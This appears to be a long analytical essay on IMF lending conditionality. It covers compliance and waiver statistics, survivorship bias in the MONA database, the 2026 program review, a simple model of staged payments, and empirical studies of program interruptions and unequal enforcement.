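A waiver rate of 10 percent per criterion could mean a much higher rate per review, since each review tests several criteria. Pakistan, for example, had seven binding targets for the end of December 2025 and met them all, according to *Making stabilisation last* (2026), a Geo.tv opinion article on the country's loan. A country with a 10 percent chance of missing each of seven targets would miss at least one at 52 percent of its reviews if the misses were independent. Real misses tend to come together, because one bad quarter can upset both the budget and the currency reserves. The true share is therefore probably lower, but the country could still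 need waivers from the Board regularly.

### The reviews missing from the database

The compliance rates are biased upwards, as the IMF points out in a footnote. When a program goes off track and stays there, the Board never completes the next review, so the figures leave out the results that stopped the program.

To see how large the bias could be, suppose ten countries each have a program with six reviews, and each review tests ten criteria. Six countries miss one criterion at every review, the Board waives it each time, and they finish their programs. The other four do equally well at their first two reviews but miss six criteria at the third. The Board doesn't complete that review, and their programs end.

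| What the invented count includes | Criteria | Met | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed reviews only, as in MONA | 440 | 396 | 90% |
| Completed reviews and the four failed ones | 480 | 412 | 86% |
| All 60 planned reviews, with nothing met after a program ends | 600 | 412 | 69% |

Adding the four failed reviews changes the rate only a little, because there are many more completed ones. Most of the gap comes from the reviews that were due after the programs had collapsed. Counting all of those criteria as missed is harsh, since a government may continue some reforms after the money stops. In this example, where 40 percent of the programs failed, the realistic figure would lie between 69 and 86 percent.

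The bias also affects comparisons over time. If six of the ten invented programs collapsed in the same way, instead of four, compliance at completed reviews would still be 90 percent, but compliance across all 60 planned reviews would fall from 69 percent to 58. Similarly, in the IMF's real figures, measured compliance hardly changed between the two reviews, while IMF staff found a significant increase in programs going off track, some early on and others around the middle. The staff thought borrowing governments might have become less committed because the reforms had become politically harder. The Board's directors wanted the increase watched closely, and some asked for better monitoring of delays.

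The missing reviews also make it hard to estimate q, the probability that the IMF stops paying after a breach. The invented countries had 48 reviews with at least one missed criterion, and the Board stopped payment at four of them, or one in twelve. It stopped every program that missed six criteria and none that missed one, so q was 1 for a large breach and 0 for a small one. A government that saw only the average would wrongly conclude that it could safely ignore the conditions. To learn whether the IMF behaves this way, a researcher would need the results of the failed reviews, which MONA's compliance figures leave out.

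### Programs that stopped

Counting programs instead of criteria avoids this problem, because programs that collapsed are still counted. In an independent count of 668 IMF programs approved between 1980 and 2009, 371 (56 percent) were interrupted, and 241 (36 percent of all programs) never resumed.

An earlier draft of the count had 414 interruptions, 225 of them permanent. The later version has fewer interruptions but more permanent ones, which raises the permanent share from 54 percent to 65 percent. Removing programs from the data could explain the drop in interruptions but not the rise in permanent ones, so the later version must also have added programs or reclassified existing ones. The permanent share is therefore an uncertain measure of how often stopped programs recover.

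An interruption means only that the Board did not complete a review on time, as happened with Sri Lanka's fifth review after the cyclone, so the 56 percent interruption rate doesn't measure how many governments broke their promises. In the published version of the count, 130 of the interrupted programs later resumed. Even a permanent stop can be harmless if a country's finances recover and it no longer wants the money. The count also ends just as the programs in the 2018 Review begin, so it can't directly correct the 90 percent figure.

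The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, also supports policy reform with loans in stages. It ended 38 percent of these loans early, close to the IMF's 36 percent. The two institutions may define an early end differently, and stopping a series of development loans is less serious than stopping a rescue. Still, the similar rates suggest that breakdowns are common when lenders pay for reform in stages, and that the IMF's particular rules don't explain most of them.

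A record of breakdowns partly helps a provider that relies on the threat to withhold later installments, because borrowers would have little reason to believe the threat if no program ever stopped. But each time a program stopped, the threat had also failed to secure the reforms.

### Whether completed programs worked

IMF staff also judged whether the programs had achieved their aims. They rated 78 of the 133, leaving out those that were still running or had too little data.

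| Type of program | Successful | Partially successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lending (28 rated) | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Low-income facilities (50 rated) | 28% | 48% | 24% |

The IMF summarized these figures by saying that three-quarters of programs achieved at least some success. That total includes partial successes, a category with a generous standard. For low-income countries, staff looked at five indicators: social spending, public investment, tax revenue, growth and inflation. A program was successful if the country met at least three of the five targets without a substantial deterioration in its debt rating. Meeting one target was enough for partial success, with the same condition on the debt rating.

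IMF staff rated an ordinary loan a success if the country no longer needed substantial IMF money afterwards and its economy had become less vulnerable to a new crisis. They rated it a partial success if only one of these was true. Of the 39 ordinary programs that had ended, 20 had no successor within two years, 12 were followed by arrangements meant mainly to reassure others about the country's policies, and seven were followed by a new loan that the country drew on.

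Programs that completed their reviews were much more likely to succeed, and the IMF called completion an important driver of success. This is weak evidence that conditional payment works. Countries that stayed in a program did carry out more of the reforms, but a war or a collapse in export prices can both stop a program and ruin its results. IMF staff also treated completion as a proxy for ownership, meaning a government's commitment to its program, and a committed government might have done well under any payment schedule. Circumstances clearly mattered too, since countries recovering from the 2008 financial crisis did better than commodity exporters, whose export prices fell sharply from late 2014.

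Many low-income countries are in IMF programs most of the time. About two-thirds of those eligible had at least one arrangement between 2010 and 2017, and roughly half of that group had a program during at least six of the eight years. Such a country often receives the last tranche of one loan and then the first tranche of another. A high completion rate in these countries would therefore be weak evidence of how a borrower behaves when it expects no more money.

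### How borrowers met their targets

How often borrowers meet a condition depends partly on what it demands. The 2018 Review found that borrowers met 85 percent of the limits on a central bank's net domestic assets (roughly, the credit it has extended at home) and 83 percent of the limits on base or reserve money. The rate was 99 percent for inflation consultation clauses, like the one in Sri Lanka's program, and 100 percent for a newer kind of consultation clause for countries that are still changing how they run monetary policy.

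Inflation consultation clauses are hard to break, because inflation outside the band leads only to a consultation. Inflation forecast errors were similar whichever kind of condition a program used. They were smallest in programs with consultation clauses, but IMF staff thought the countries using them may have had more capable central banks to begin with. A program could therefore raise its compliance rate by ten or fifteen percentage points by changing the type of clause, without changing the economy much.

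Governments can also meet a demanding target in a way that defeats part of its purpose. The 2018 Review found that countries often achieved their planned budget adjustment, but through measures less favorable to growth than intended. Governments in countries hit by the financial crisis tended to cut investment because it was quicker and politically easier than reforming pensions, public wages or energy subsidies. In the low-income programs, most countries met their social spending targets, but most fell short on public investment, revenue and growth.

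Pakistan did something similar on a small scale. It met the seven binding targets for December 2025, including the one on the budget balance, but missed indicative targets for total tax revenue and for income tax from retailers. Geo.tv notes that it took 100 billion rupees out of its public investment program to help finance temporary fuel support. It also reported 557,000 new income tax returns with tax due, above a target of 500,000, but tax collection was 611 billion rupees short by the end of March. A government under pressure will meet the conditions its loan payments depend on, and it may sacrifice other conditions to do so.

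Some misses, by contrast, began with the IMF's own forecasts. Growth under the 2011–2017 programs fell short of projections by slightly more than one percentage point in the short run and about one and a half points over the medium term. In a regression analysis, IMF staff attributed about a quarter of the short-term error to weak trading partners and commodity prices, and another quarter to underestimating how much budget cuts and other adjustment would slow the economy. Half was unexplained. About two-thirds of the documents requesting a program acknowledged that the risks to the forecast were mostly on the downside, which suggests that staff knew the central forecast was optimistic.

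In the small model, a willing recipient missed targets only through bad luck, but a provider that bases its targets on optimistic forecasts makes misses more likely. It must then either punish governments for its own mistakes by withholding support or grant so many waivers that the targets lose their force.

### The 2026 review

The IMF (2026) based its next review on 132 programs. According to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*, these ran between January 2018 and December 2024, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Board concluded the review on 14 September 2026. The review found that programs had responded quickly to shocks and spared countries overly severe adjustment. Countries that took timely measures and stuck to them rebuilt their financial buffers. In others, repeated shocks and failures to carry out the program prevented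 a lasting recovery.

Geo.tv reports that governments met more than 80 percent of structural conditions, on time or late, about the same as in the 2018 Review. But of the reforms that the IMF had divided into a sequence of steps, only 27 percent became deeper at each step. For instance, a government might meet one condition by publishing a plan for its state-owned companies and the next by publishing another plan, without being asked to change how the companies operate. After a government met the first condition on state-owned companies or trade, there was often little follow-up.

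The Board concluded that programs should carry fewer conditions, limited to measures essential for restoring stability, and should sequence larger reforms more carefully. A shorter list would make each condition matter more in the decision to pay. It might also lower the measured compliance rate, because the remaining conditions would be harder to meet, so a fall in that rate after 2026 would not necessarily mean that borrowers had become less cooperative.

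The IMF also plans more systematic assessments at the end of each program. These could fill part of the gap in MONA if staff assess programs that collapse as thoroughly as those that finish.

### Early reform and early money

The most disputed part of the 2026 review is about timing. Most directors supported cutting budgets and raising taxes early in a program, where necessary and feasible. The IMF's evidence links strong early adjustment to better results later. But governments able and willing to act early probably have other advantages too, so the link doesn't prove that early action caused the better results.

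Paying a large share of the loan early has the opposite effect on leverage from this kind of front-loading. The IMF (2023) warned in a blog post that when the money comes early and the reforms late, it is harder for a program to establish credibility and attract other lenders, which puts the completion of reviews at risk.

The small model shows why the timing of reform matters even if the payments stay the same. In the earlier schedule of five tranches of 20, with q at 0.5 and no discounting, reform cost 12 at every stage and the recipient cheated only at the last one. The table keeps the total cost at 60 but puts the hardest reforms at the beginning or the end.

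| Stage | Cost, hard reforms first | Leverage | Cost, hard reforms last | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 32 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 12 | 28 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 23 | 10 | 19 |
| 4 | 8 | 17 | 12 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 10 (fails) |

The recipient complies at every stage if the hard reforms come first, because the provider asks for the most when it has the most left to withhold. If the hard reforms come last, the recipient complies until the final stage, then skips the largest reform. If the provider also pays most of the money early, in tranches of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10, the recipient complies only at the first two stages. By then it has received 70 of the 100 and carried out reforms that cost it 14, out of a total reform cost of 60.

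Borrowers have good reason to resist early reform. In the example, a recipient expects to gain 40 overall if the hard reforms come first and 54 if they come last. Early reform can also fail when a government needs money urgently. If the recipient halves the value of everything for each stage it has to wait (δ = 0.5), the leverage over it at stage 1 falls to about 14. This is well below the reforms' cost of 24, so it skips the first and largest set. The provider could respond by making those reforms prior actions, so that refusing them would certainly stop the payment. The recipient would then have about 29 at stake and would comply.

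Several directors did not want early adjustment to become a general recommendation, especially for low-income countries and states affected by conflict, Channel Africa reports. Civil society groups had also raised the issue before the Board decided. The IMF (2026) received 83 responses to a public consultation it held between March and May. In Oxfam's press release of 24 September, *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026), policy adviser Nabil Abdo said the Board had dismissed the warnings even though many of its members shared them. He compared early adjustment to the failed "shock therapy" of the past and expected it to mean large, sudden spending cuts that would fall on ordinary people, but he welcomed the Board's recognition that program design has to take account of who bears the cost.

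Abdo's objection is about harm to the population, but it also bears on compliance. In the model, moving a reform to an earlier stage does not change its burden on the government. If sudden cuts provoke protests that gradual ones would not, the burden at stage 1 could exceed even the leverage the provider has at the start. A government that had agreed to the schedule in good faith would then abandon it at the first review.

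## Statistical studies of why programs break down

A government may drop a program because of mass protests, because a drought left it without money, or because it never meant to comply. A list of interrupted programs doesn't show which of these causes applied. Researchers have tried to tell them apart by studying the histories of individual programs and by comparing large numbers of programs statistically.

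### Sorting interruptions by cause

Mauro Mecagni examined 36 programs for low-income countries between 1986 and 1994 in *The Causes of Program Interruptions*, a chapter in a 1999 IMF book. He counted an interruption when a review or the next arrangement came more than six months late. Only 28 percent of the programs avoided one, according to a survey of this literature by Arpac and colleagues. Mecagni found 51 interruptions in all, so the interrupted programs averaged about two each.

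According to *Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021), Mecagni attributed 33 of the 51 cases to policy slippage, meaning the government had not done what it agreed to do. In ten cases, the government itself had broken down and nobody could carry on with the program. In the other eight, the government and the IMF disagreed about future reforms.

The threat to withhold a tranche can do little when no working government can respond to it. A disagreement over future reforms can stop a program even if the government has kept every promise so far. The small model's choice between complying and cheating therefore applies mainly to the 33 slippages. Mecagni traced these to political events, economic shocks and natural disasters, and did not find that program design or poor monitoring was to blame.

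He can't tell how much any of these causes raised the risk of a breakdown, because he looked for causes only where a program had stopped. Many governments probably kept their programs going through a bad harvest or a cabinet crisis. The categories also involve judgment, since a government that overspends before an election after a bad harvest could count as a political case or an economic one.

### Domestic politics

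A regression can include programs that survived as well as those that broke down. It estimates how the risk of a breakdown changes with one factor while holding the others constant. *What Determines the Success or Failure of Fund-Supported Programs?* (Ivanova, Mayer and colleagues, 2001) covers 170 arrangements approved in 95 countries between 1992 and 1998. It uses three imperfect measures of implementation: whether a program stopped for good, how much of the money the IMF paid out, and how many of the conditions in the MONA database the government met. Its model treats all three as indicators of overall implementation, which can't be observed directly, and estimates which factors affect it.

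The revised version, *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (2003), concluded that implementation depends mainly on domestic politics. Programs did worse where special interests were strong, the government was unstable or divided, the bureaucracy was inefficient, or the population was split by language or ethnicity. The IMF's own effort, the extent and structure of its conditions, and the state of the economy at the start made no material difference. The hidden quantity has no natural unit, so these results are easier to read as a list of influences than as a measure of how strong each one is.

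The study's weak point is its measure of special interests, the largest share of seats in parliament held by parties for religious, nationalist, regional or rural groups. This measure leaves out unions that can close the ports and gives little weight to small parties that can bring down a coalition. The three symptoms are also only loosely correlated. In data for 1992 to 2004, Arpac and colleagues found a correlation of −0.75 between a permanent stop and the share of money paid, but only about 0.4 in absolute value between the MONA measure and either of the others. A factor can therefore appear to matter under one measure but not another.

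In *The influence of elections on IMF programme interruptions*, Dreher (2003) used data on 104 countries from 1975 to 1998. He inferred a breakdown from the money a country left undrawn in a program year, assuming equal tranches, and estimated the risk with a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. On average, programs were more likely to break down before elections. The increase was smaller in more democratic countries, and in full democracies breakdowns were rarer before elections. Dreher also found that breakdowns were more common in countries with high government consumption, a lot of short-term debt or low incomes at the start.

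However, this measure counts governments that no longer need the money as failures, and it can also count those that were scheduled to receive less in a given year.

*Promises Made, Promises Broken* (Joyce 2006) covers 1975 to 1999. An earlier version used 384 programs in 77 countries and related the share of the loan paid out to features of the country, with a tobit model, which allows for a share that can't go below zero or above 100 percent. Countries more open to trade were more likely to complete their programs, and regimes that had been in power longer were less likely to. One explanation is that interest groups in a long-lived regime have had time to organise. Political cohesion had no significant effect in the earlier version, but the published one lists the government's ideological cohesion among the influences. The results deserve some caution because they depend this much on the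 details of the model.

### Counting the actors who can block a reform

Drazen's theory concerns groups with enough power to stop a reform, which is different from the number of seats they hold. *Stop Interrupting* (Arpac, Bird and Mandilaras, 2008) used a newer World Bank index that comes closer to measuring this power. The index counts the veto players in a political system, including a coalition party only if the government needs that party's votes to keep its majority.

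The 2006 version of the study covers 218 programs from 1992 to 2004, of which 145 had enough data for the main regression. About 40 percent of programs stopped permanently, and each additional veto player raised that risk by 4.6 percentage points. Greater trade openness lowered the risk by about two points for every ten-point increase in trade as a percentage of national income.

These estimates are less certain than they look. Arpac and colleagues started with 21 candidate variables and dropped those that were not significant at the 10 percent level, which left three. About two of the 21 would pass that test by chance even if none mattered. The veto-player result is the most reliable of the three because it also held, at a stricter level of significance, when the researchers measured implementation by the share of money paid.

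The model also predicts program failures poorly. It correctly classified 82 percent of the programs that survived but only 41 percent of those that stopped. Its six worst misses were programs in Indonesia, Guyana, Jordan, the Philippines, Kyrgyzstan and the Congo, all from 1996 to 1998. When the researchers removed these, the estimated effect of a veto player rose to 7.1 points, but removing the cases a model gets wrong nearly always makes it look better. The researchers suspected that many programs fail for country-specific reasons, which a large comparison can't detect.

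### Too many conditions

Mecagni and the IMF team both concluded that program design wasn't the problem. Reinsberg and colleagues, who made the count of 668 programs, disagree. They argue that IMF programs often contain more conditions than even a willing government could meet, and that this causes many of the breakdowns.

The study measures whether a program was permanently interrupted. It counts only binding conditions (prior actions and performance criteria) from a program's first year, which excludes conditions the IMF added later because the program was already in trouble. The main probit regression covers 599 programs from 1980 to 2009.

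A program with more conditions at the outset was more likely to stop for good. Reinsberg and colleagues report that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of conditions, a typical difference between programs, raised the likelihood of this by at least 2.4 percent. In a second analysis, meant to separate causation from correlation, the figure was at least 11.5 percent. The gap between these figures is hard to reconcile with the underlying coefficients, 0.013 and 0.021 per condition, which differ by a factor of less than two.

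For a program with the average 36 percent risk of a permanent stop, ten more binding conditions would raise the risk to about 41 percent using the first coefficient and 44 percent using the second. That is a meaningful increase, but the regression explains very little of the difference between programs that survived and programs that didn't.

The researchers tested the result against five sets of controls:

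- the state of the economy, including income, growth, reserves, debt payments and shocks during the program
- domestic politics, including elections, veto players, civil war and the capacity of the state
- ties to powerful shareholders, such as voting with the United States at the United Nations
- the country's earlier programs with the IMF, and failures among similar borrowers
- the length and size of the loan, and the share of conditions that the Board waived

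The link between conditions and failure held in each set. Low or falling currency reserves also raised the risk of failure. Waivers were associated with a lower risk, as expected. If the Board waived ten percentage points more of a program's conditions, the coefficient implies that the risk would fall from 36 to about 28 percent.

None of the political variables had a significant effect on permanent interruptions, which puts the study at odds with much of the earlier work.

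| Suspected cause of breakdown | Found a link | Found no clear link |
|---|---|---|
| Actors able to block reform | Arpac and colleagues | Reinsberg and colleagues |
| Parties representing special interests | Ivanova and colleagues | Dreher; Joyce; Arpac and colleagues |
| A coming election | Dreher, except in full democracies | Arpac and colleagues; Reinsberg and colleagues |
| A weak economy at the start | Dreher; Reinsberg and colleagues | Ivanova and colleagues; Arpac and colleagues |
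| Many conditions | Reinsberg and colleagues | Ivanova and colleagues |

Some of these conflicts may be smaller than they look. The two studies of veto players used different indexes and periods. Reinsberg and colleagues did find an election effect when they included temporary interruptions, but it was the opposite of Dreher's average effect, with programs less likely to stop around a legislative election.

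The conflict over the number of conditions could be due to sample size. The main coefficient is 0.013, with a standard error (the usual measure of imprecision) of 0.005. If the IMF team's 170 programs had followed the same pattern, the standard error would have been about 0.009, and the effect would have been indistinguishable from zero. The team's failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

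### Why the IMF would ask for too much

Reinsberg and colleagues trace the long lists of conditions to the way the IMF drafts a program. The regional department, which knows the country best, writes the first version. Other departments then review it, and each can add conditions on the subjects it cares about. The most powerful of them, the Strategy, Policy and Review Department, compares programs across the world and usually wants tougher terms. Staff avoid taking disagreements to senior management because doing so harms their reputation, so the regional department tends to give way. A former head of IMF missions told the researchers that staff lose little standing if the program later fails.

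The borrower signs because it needs the money and expects the Board to waive some of the conditions it can't meet. One loan to Indonesia carried 117 conditions. The IMF's official historian later said of the full list, "It was impossible, and everybody recognized it was impossible." If misses were independent, even a government with a 98 percent chance of meeting each condition would have only a 9 percent chance of meeting all 117.

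A long list of conditions can weaken a program in two ways. In the small model, extra conditions raise the cost of compliance, c, without increasing the payment. If both sides expect waivers, the extra conditions also lower q, making the threat behind each demand less believable.

The evidence for this account of the IMF's departments comes mostly from interviews and internal evaluations, and it is weaker than the evidence that long lists fail. The researchers tested the account indirectly, reasoning that senior officials and large shareholders would restrain the departments on programs they cared about. The link between conditions and failure appeared only when the large shareholders were relatively divided, judging by their votes at the United Nations, and only for loans that took longer than the median time to approve. Both results fit the theory, but they would also fit a simpler one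 in which the IMF goes easy on important borrowers once they miss a condition.

The paper's claims about waivers are also in some tension. It rejects the idea that staff deliberately ask for more than they expect to get, partly because interruptions harm borrowers. But the same harm should make borrowers reluctant to sign an impossible program in the hope of a waiver, and the paper says they do sign such programs. The historian's remark about Indonesia suggests that both sides knew what they were signing.

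The finding also comes from a period when the IMF could make reforms binding. The data end in 2009, the year it stopped using reforms as performance criteria. Reinsberg and colleagues tested non-binding conditions separately and found no sign that they made failure more likely. In some versions of the test, they were associated with a lower risk. The study therefore doesn't show that a long list of non-binding benchmarks stops payments today, though such a list may overload a ministry. The result applies more directly to a provider that intends to make every condition binding.

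The type of condition also mattered. Programs with more conditions on freeing prices or reforming institutions were more likely to stop permanently, while those with more revenue measures had fewer temporary interruptions. The link with the total number of conditions held after the researchers controlled for each type in turn.

### Whether hard cases simply attract more conditions

Another possible explanation is that the IMF attaches more conditions to loans for countries in worse trouble, whose programs would have broken down anyway.

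Reinsberg and colleagues first respond that the bias should run the other way. If IMF staff expect a country to struggle, they have a reason to ask for less, which would hide the harm done by long lists of conditions. The researchers' own data support this only in part. Countries in civil war, first-time borrowers, and countries whose peers had recently failed received fewer conditions. But countries with heavier debt payments received more, and heavy debt is the kind of trouble the rival explanation relies on.

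The second answer is to compare each country with itself. Many countries borrowed repeatedly, and within the same country the programs with more conditions failed more often. This rules out permanent features, such as weak courts, as the explanation. But countries could still have received more conditions in their worst years, when programs were also more likely to fail. Countries whose programs all survived or all failed add no information to this kind of comparison.

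The third answer uses an instrument, a source of variation in the number of conditions that should have no other connection with failure. The researchers multiplied the number of countries under IMF programs in a given year by the average number of conditions each country received over the whole period. When many countries were under programs, those that usually receive long lists of conditions received especially long ones. A single country's hidden problems can't explain how many other countries were borrowing, so the extra conditions should be unrelated to those problems. The estimate grew from 0.013 to 0.021, whereas it should have shrunk if hard cases had produced the original correlation.

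This is the study's best argument, but it has a gap. Many countries borrow at once when the world economy is in a slump. If slumps do the most harm to countries that usually receive long lists of conditions, those countries' programs would fail more often in such years for reasons unrelated to the conditions. The researchers control for slumps that affect all countries equally and for lasting differences between countries, and they consider any further link highly unlikely. Two other instruments gave similar results, but one of them, the average number of conditions in programs starting in the same region and year, has much the same weakness because crises often spread within a region.

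The hard-cases explanation probably accounts for only part of the correlation. A modest causal effect fits the evidence best, and the small model gives a reason to expect one.

Every study here has a further selection problem. The studies include only governments that signed a program, and the Board is supposed to approve only programs it expects the government to carry out. Arpac and colleagues find this reassuring because every country in their data signed. That does make the countries easier to compare, but it also means the results describe governments that had already passed a screening, and they could be a poor guide for a provider with looser or stricter admission.

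### Whether a larger loan helps

The small model predicts that governments with more to gain are more likely to comply, and one result supports this. In the regression by Arpac and colleagues, each increase in loan size equal to the country's full quota reduced the risk of a permanent stop by 6.7 percentage points. But loan size had no significant effect when they used the share of money paid out as the outcome instead, and Reinsberg and colleagues found no effect in their main regression.

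Neither result cleanly isolates the effect of loan size, because the IMF decides how much to lend after looking at the borrower. It may lend more to governments it trusts, which would make large loans appear to work, or more in the deepest crises, which would make them appear useless.

Both studies also measure the loan as a single total. A program that paid out half its money on the first day looks the same in their data as one that held half back for the last review, so the studies can't test the models' main claim about schedules, that compliance depends on how much the provider can still withhold.

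### How few cases an estimate can rest on

The result of a regression on hundreds of observations may depend mostly on a few of them. In *Are International Monetary Fund (IMF) programs really (in)effective?*, Sadeh, Bitton and Reinsberg worked out how often this happens in research on the IMF.

Suppose a researcher wants the effect of the number of conditions and controls for income, debt and so on. If those controls already predict a program's number of conditions almost exactly, the program adds little new information. If they are far off, it adds a lot. The weight of each observation is the square of this prediction error. If s is an observation's share of the total weight, the effective sample size is:

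1 / (sum of s² over all observations)

With 100 programs of equal weight, the effective sample size is 100. If instead the prediction is off by one condition for 90 programs and by five for the other ten, those ten carry almost three-quarters of the weight, and the effective sample size falls to about 18.

Sadeh and colleagues applied this to 977 estimates from 29 published studies. The median effective sample was about 17 percent of the nominal sample. It was below 7 percent for nearly a quarter of the estimates and never above 70 percent. In one study with data on more than 100 countries, Britain supplied 34 percent of the weight, and the effective sample was 9 to 11 observations.

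The 29 studies examine how IMF programs affect growth, health, conflict and similar outcomes. Research on these effects remains active. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, an April 2026 policy brief by Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, draws on 21 recent peer-reviewed studies as well as the IMF's own research. Studies of interruption address a different question and usually treat each program as one observation, whereas the 29 studies have one observation for each country and year. The 17 percent figure therefore doesn't directly apply to studies of interruption.

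The reasons for small effective samples do apply here, at least to studies of the number of conditions. Sadeh and colleagues found that the effective sample, as a share of the full data, was at least 12 percentage points smaller for estimates using conditions than for other estimates. Using instruments and comparing each country with itself reduced it further. *Unimplementable by design?*, which Reinsberg also co-wrote, does all three. The methods that best address the hard-cases objection are therefore also the most likely to produce results that depend on a few programs.

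A small effective sample limits how widely an estimate applies, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong. If the median share held for the main regression on conditions, its 599 programs would carry about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones. How widely the result applied would then depend heavily on which programs had the most weight. If most of the weight fell on programs with exceptionally long lists of conditions, the study would be good evidence for halving such lists, but much weaker evidence that a program with 12 conditions would do better with eight.

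## Whether the IMF enforces its conditions equally

Research on why IMF programs break down mostly focuses on the borrower. But the IMF also decides whether a missed condition stops the money, and the large shareholders on its Board have foreign policy interests. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Stone (2004) gives the example of Pakistan, which lost access to IMF money when it tested a nuclear weapon and regained it in 2001 when it agreed to help the United States against the Taliban, though its economic management was poor throughout.

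If such cases are common, the probability that a breach stops the payments (q in the small model) differs from country to country. A government with a powerful ally could then ignore conditions that governments without one have to meet.

### Three kinds of leniency

A lender can favour a borrower in three ways, which affect the borrower's incentives differently.

| Form of leniency | What the borrower gains | Effect in the small model | Likely trace in the payment record |
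|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter conditions | Fewer or easier demands | Lower cost of complying, c | Fewer interruptions |
| Easier waivers | Payment despite a missed criterion | Lower q | No interruption, even after a breach |
| Shorter suspensions | An early return to payment | A smaller loss after a stop | More interruptions, but brief ones |

Shorter suspensions can lead to more interruptions because a government that expects a suspension to last only a few months has less reason to avoid one. A researcher who only counted interruptions could therefore mistake a favoured borrower for one that the IMF treats harshly.

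### Lighter conditions for useful countries

*Independent Actor or Agent?* (Dreher and Jensen, 2007) examined 206 letters of intent that 38 countries sent to the IMF between April 1997 and February 2003. Countries that voted more like the United States in the UN General Assembly had fewer conditions on their loans. The working-paper version adds that this advantage was greatest before elections, when countries not allied with the United States had to accept more conditions than usual. This pattern would make sense if the United States wanted friendly governments to win.

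A government that votes with the United States may get fewer IMF conditions because it already runs its economy in ways the IMF likes, rather than because of its votes. To avoid this problem, *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2013) looks at countries with temporary seats on the UN Security Council. Ten of the Council's 15 members serve two-year terms and can't be re-elected immediately. While they serve, their votes on sanctions and military action are valuable to the IMF's main shareholders. Each region fills a fixed number of these seats, often by taking turns, so a country's term has little to do with the state of its economy.

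The study covers up to 314 arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Council members had about 30 percent fewer conditions than other borrowers, a difference of about two and a half against an average of about eight. The difference was clearest for the conditions that can stop a payment (prior actions and performance criteria) and weaker for structural benchmarks. It was concentrated in a few areas, such as debt repayment, credit to the government and domestic prices.

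Temporary seats on the UN Security Council rotate, but they aren't assigned at random. Brazil and Japan win most often in their regions, and about a fifth of elections are contested. A country that can win a contested seat may also be better at negotiating with the IMF. There are also fairly few useful cases. Five seats open each year, and on average one goes to the mostly rich Western group, which leaves about 68 terms over the 17 years. Only some of those countries were borrowing. Still, according to earlier work that Dreher and colleagues cite, a country's advantages at the IMF fade when its term ends. Its negotiators wouldn't lose their skill at that point, so the political explanation is more convincing.

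The study can't show exactly when the leniency occurs. The IMF's MONA database recorded the conditions that staff assessed during a program but not when each one was added, so some could have been dropped after the program began. The result for prior actions suggests that part of the leniency comes at the start, since many prior actions precede the first payment. Counting conditions also doesn't measure how demanding each one is.

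An earlier paper by the same team, *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?*, used data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004. It found that Council members were more likely to be in an IMF program, but their loans were no larger. A Council seat therefore seems to make a loan easier to get without increasing the amount the IMF could later withhold.

Estimates by Reinsberg and colleagues imply that removing two or three binding conditions would also lower an average program's risk of a permanent stop, by only one or two percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two studies count conditions differently, but it suggests that having fewer conditions does little by itself to reduce the threat of losing the money.

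### How long payments stay suspended

Stone's study of Africa looks at enforcement more directly. It uses monthly data on 53 countries from 1990 to 2000 to measure how long each one stayed cut off from IMF money after its program went off track. Stone chose this measure because a missed performance criterion usually stops the tranche automatically, without Board discussion, while the Board has more discretion over whether to resume payments and can ease the terms.

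The IMF resumed payments sooner to countries with ties to the United States, France or Britain. The estimates in the table control for each country's economic policies and domestic politics.

| Tie to a large shareholder | Best estimate | Minimum effect, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most US aid, compared with least | Suspension of under 6 months instead of almost 24 | 4.7 months shorter |
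| Membership in the CFA franc zone | Almost 17 months shorter | 6 months shorter |
| Membership in the Commonwealth | About a year shorter | 2 weeks shorter |
| Voting most like France at the UN, compared with least | Not given | More than 7 months shorter |

The CFA zone is a group of mostly former French colonies whose currency France guarantees. The size of a country's IMF quota made no clear difference, so these results don't simply reflect the importance of large economies. Inflation, credit growth and currency reserves, which IMF targets usually cover, also made no clear difference. A sharp fall in reserves made a suspension more likely but didn't explain how long it lasted. Stone concluded that the IMF suspends programs on technical criteria but restarts them for political reasons.

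The evidence does not support the objection that aid itself helps a government rebuild its reserves and meet its targets. Aid from France, the largest donor in Africa, had no such effect, and neither did aid from Britain or the other rich countries as a group. CFA and Commonwealth members also did not stay in good standing longer before a suspension, which they should have done if their policies were better.

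The estimate for US aid depends heavily on Egypt, which received about $2 billion a year in the early 1990s, while the average in the data was $32 million. According to Stone's coefficient, an extra $32 million makes a suspended country about 2 percent more likely to start receiving loan payments again in a given month, while an extra $2 billion nearly triples its chance. The result is good evidence that Washington protected a vital ally, but weak evidence that ordinary amounts of aid brought any protection.

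The CFA estimate has a different weakness, because CFA members shared a currency whose devaluation in 1994 could have brought several programs back at once. Stone also treats a country as in bad standing whenever it has no access to IMF money, which seems to include countries that hadn't asked for a new program. CFA and Commonwealth members may have wanted IMF loans more than other countries did.

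The theory also predicts that protected countries will break their programs more often. The data support this for US aid. A country that received no US aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did at the height of American support. The estimates for ties to France also fit the prediction, but they were too imprecise to count as strong evidence.

In *Lending Credibility* (2002), Stone had already found this pattern in the post-communist countries. Those that received a lot of US aid had shorter but more frequent suspensions, and their economic policies were more erratic. Aid from other countries made no difference there either. Unlike in Africa, inflation and domestic credit strongly predicted IMF lending, so the formal targets seem to have counted for more. The link with US aid appears in both regions, which makes it less likely that Egypt alone explains it.

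Shareholders did not cause all of the unequal treatment. After controlling for policies and foreign ties, the IMF suspended loans to far-right governments in Africa for at least four months longer than loans to far-left ones. Stone attributes this to the IMF pushing harder where it thought the government was willing to reform.

None of these studies measures waivers. If the Board waives a missed criterion at a scheduled review and pays on time, Stone's data don't count it as a suspension. Easier waivers should have given Egypt longer spells in good standing, but it had shorter ones. Either the Board didn't favour Egypt much with waivers, or Egypt missed so many targets that waivers couldn't cover them.

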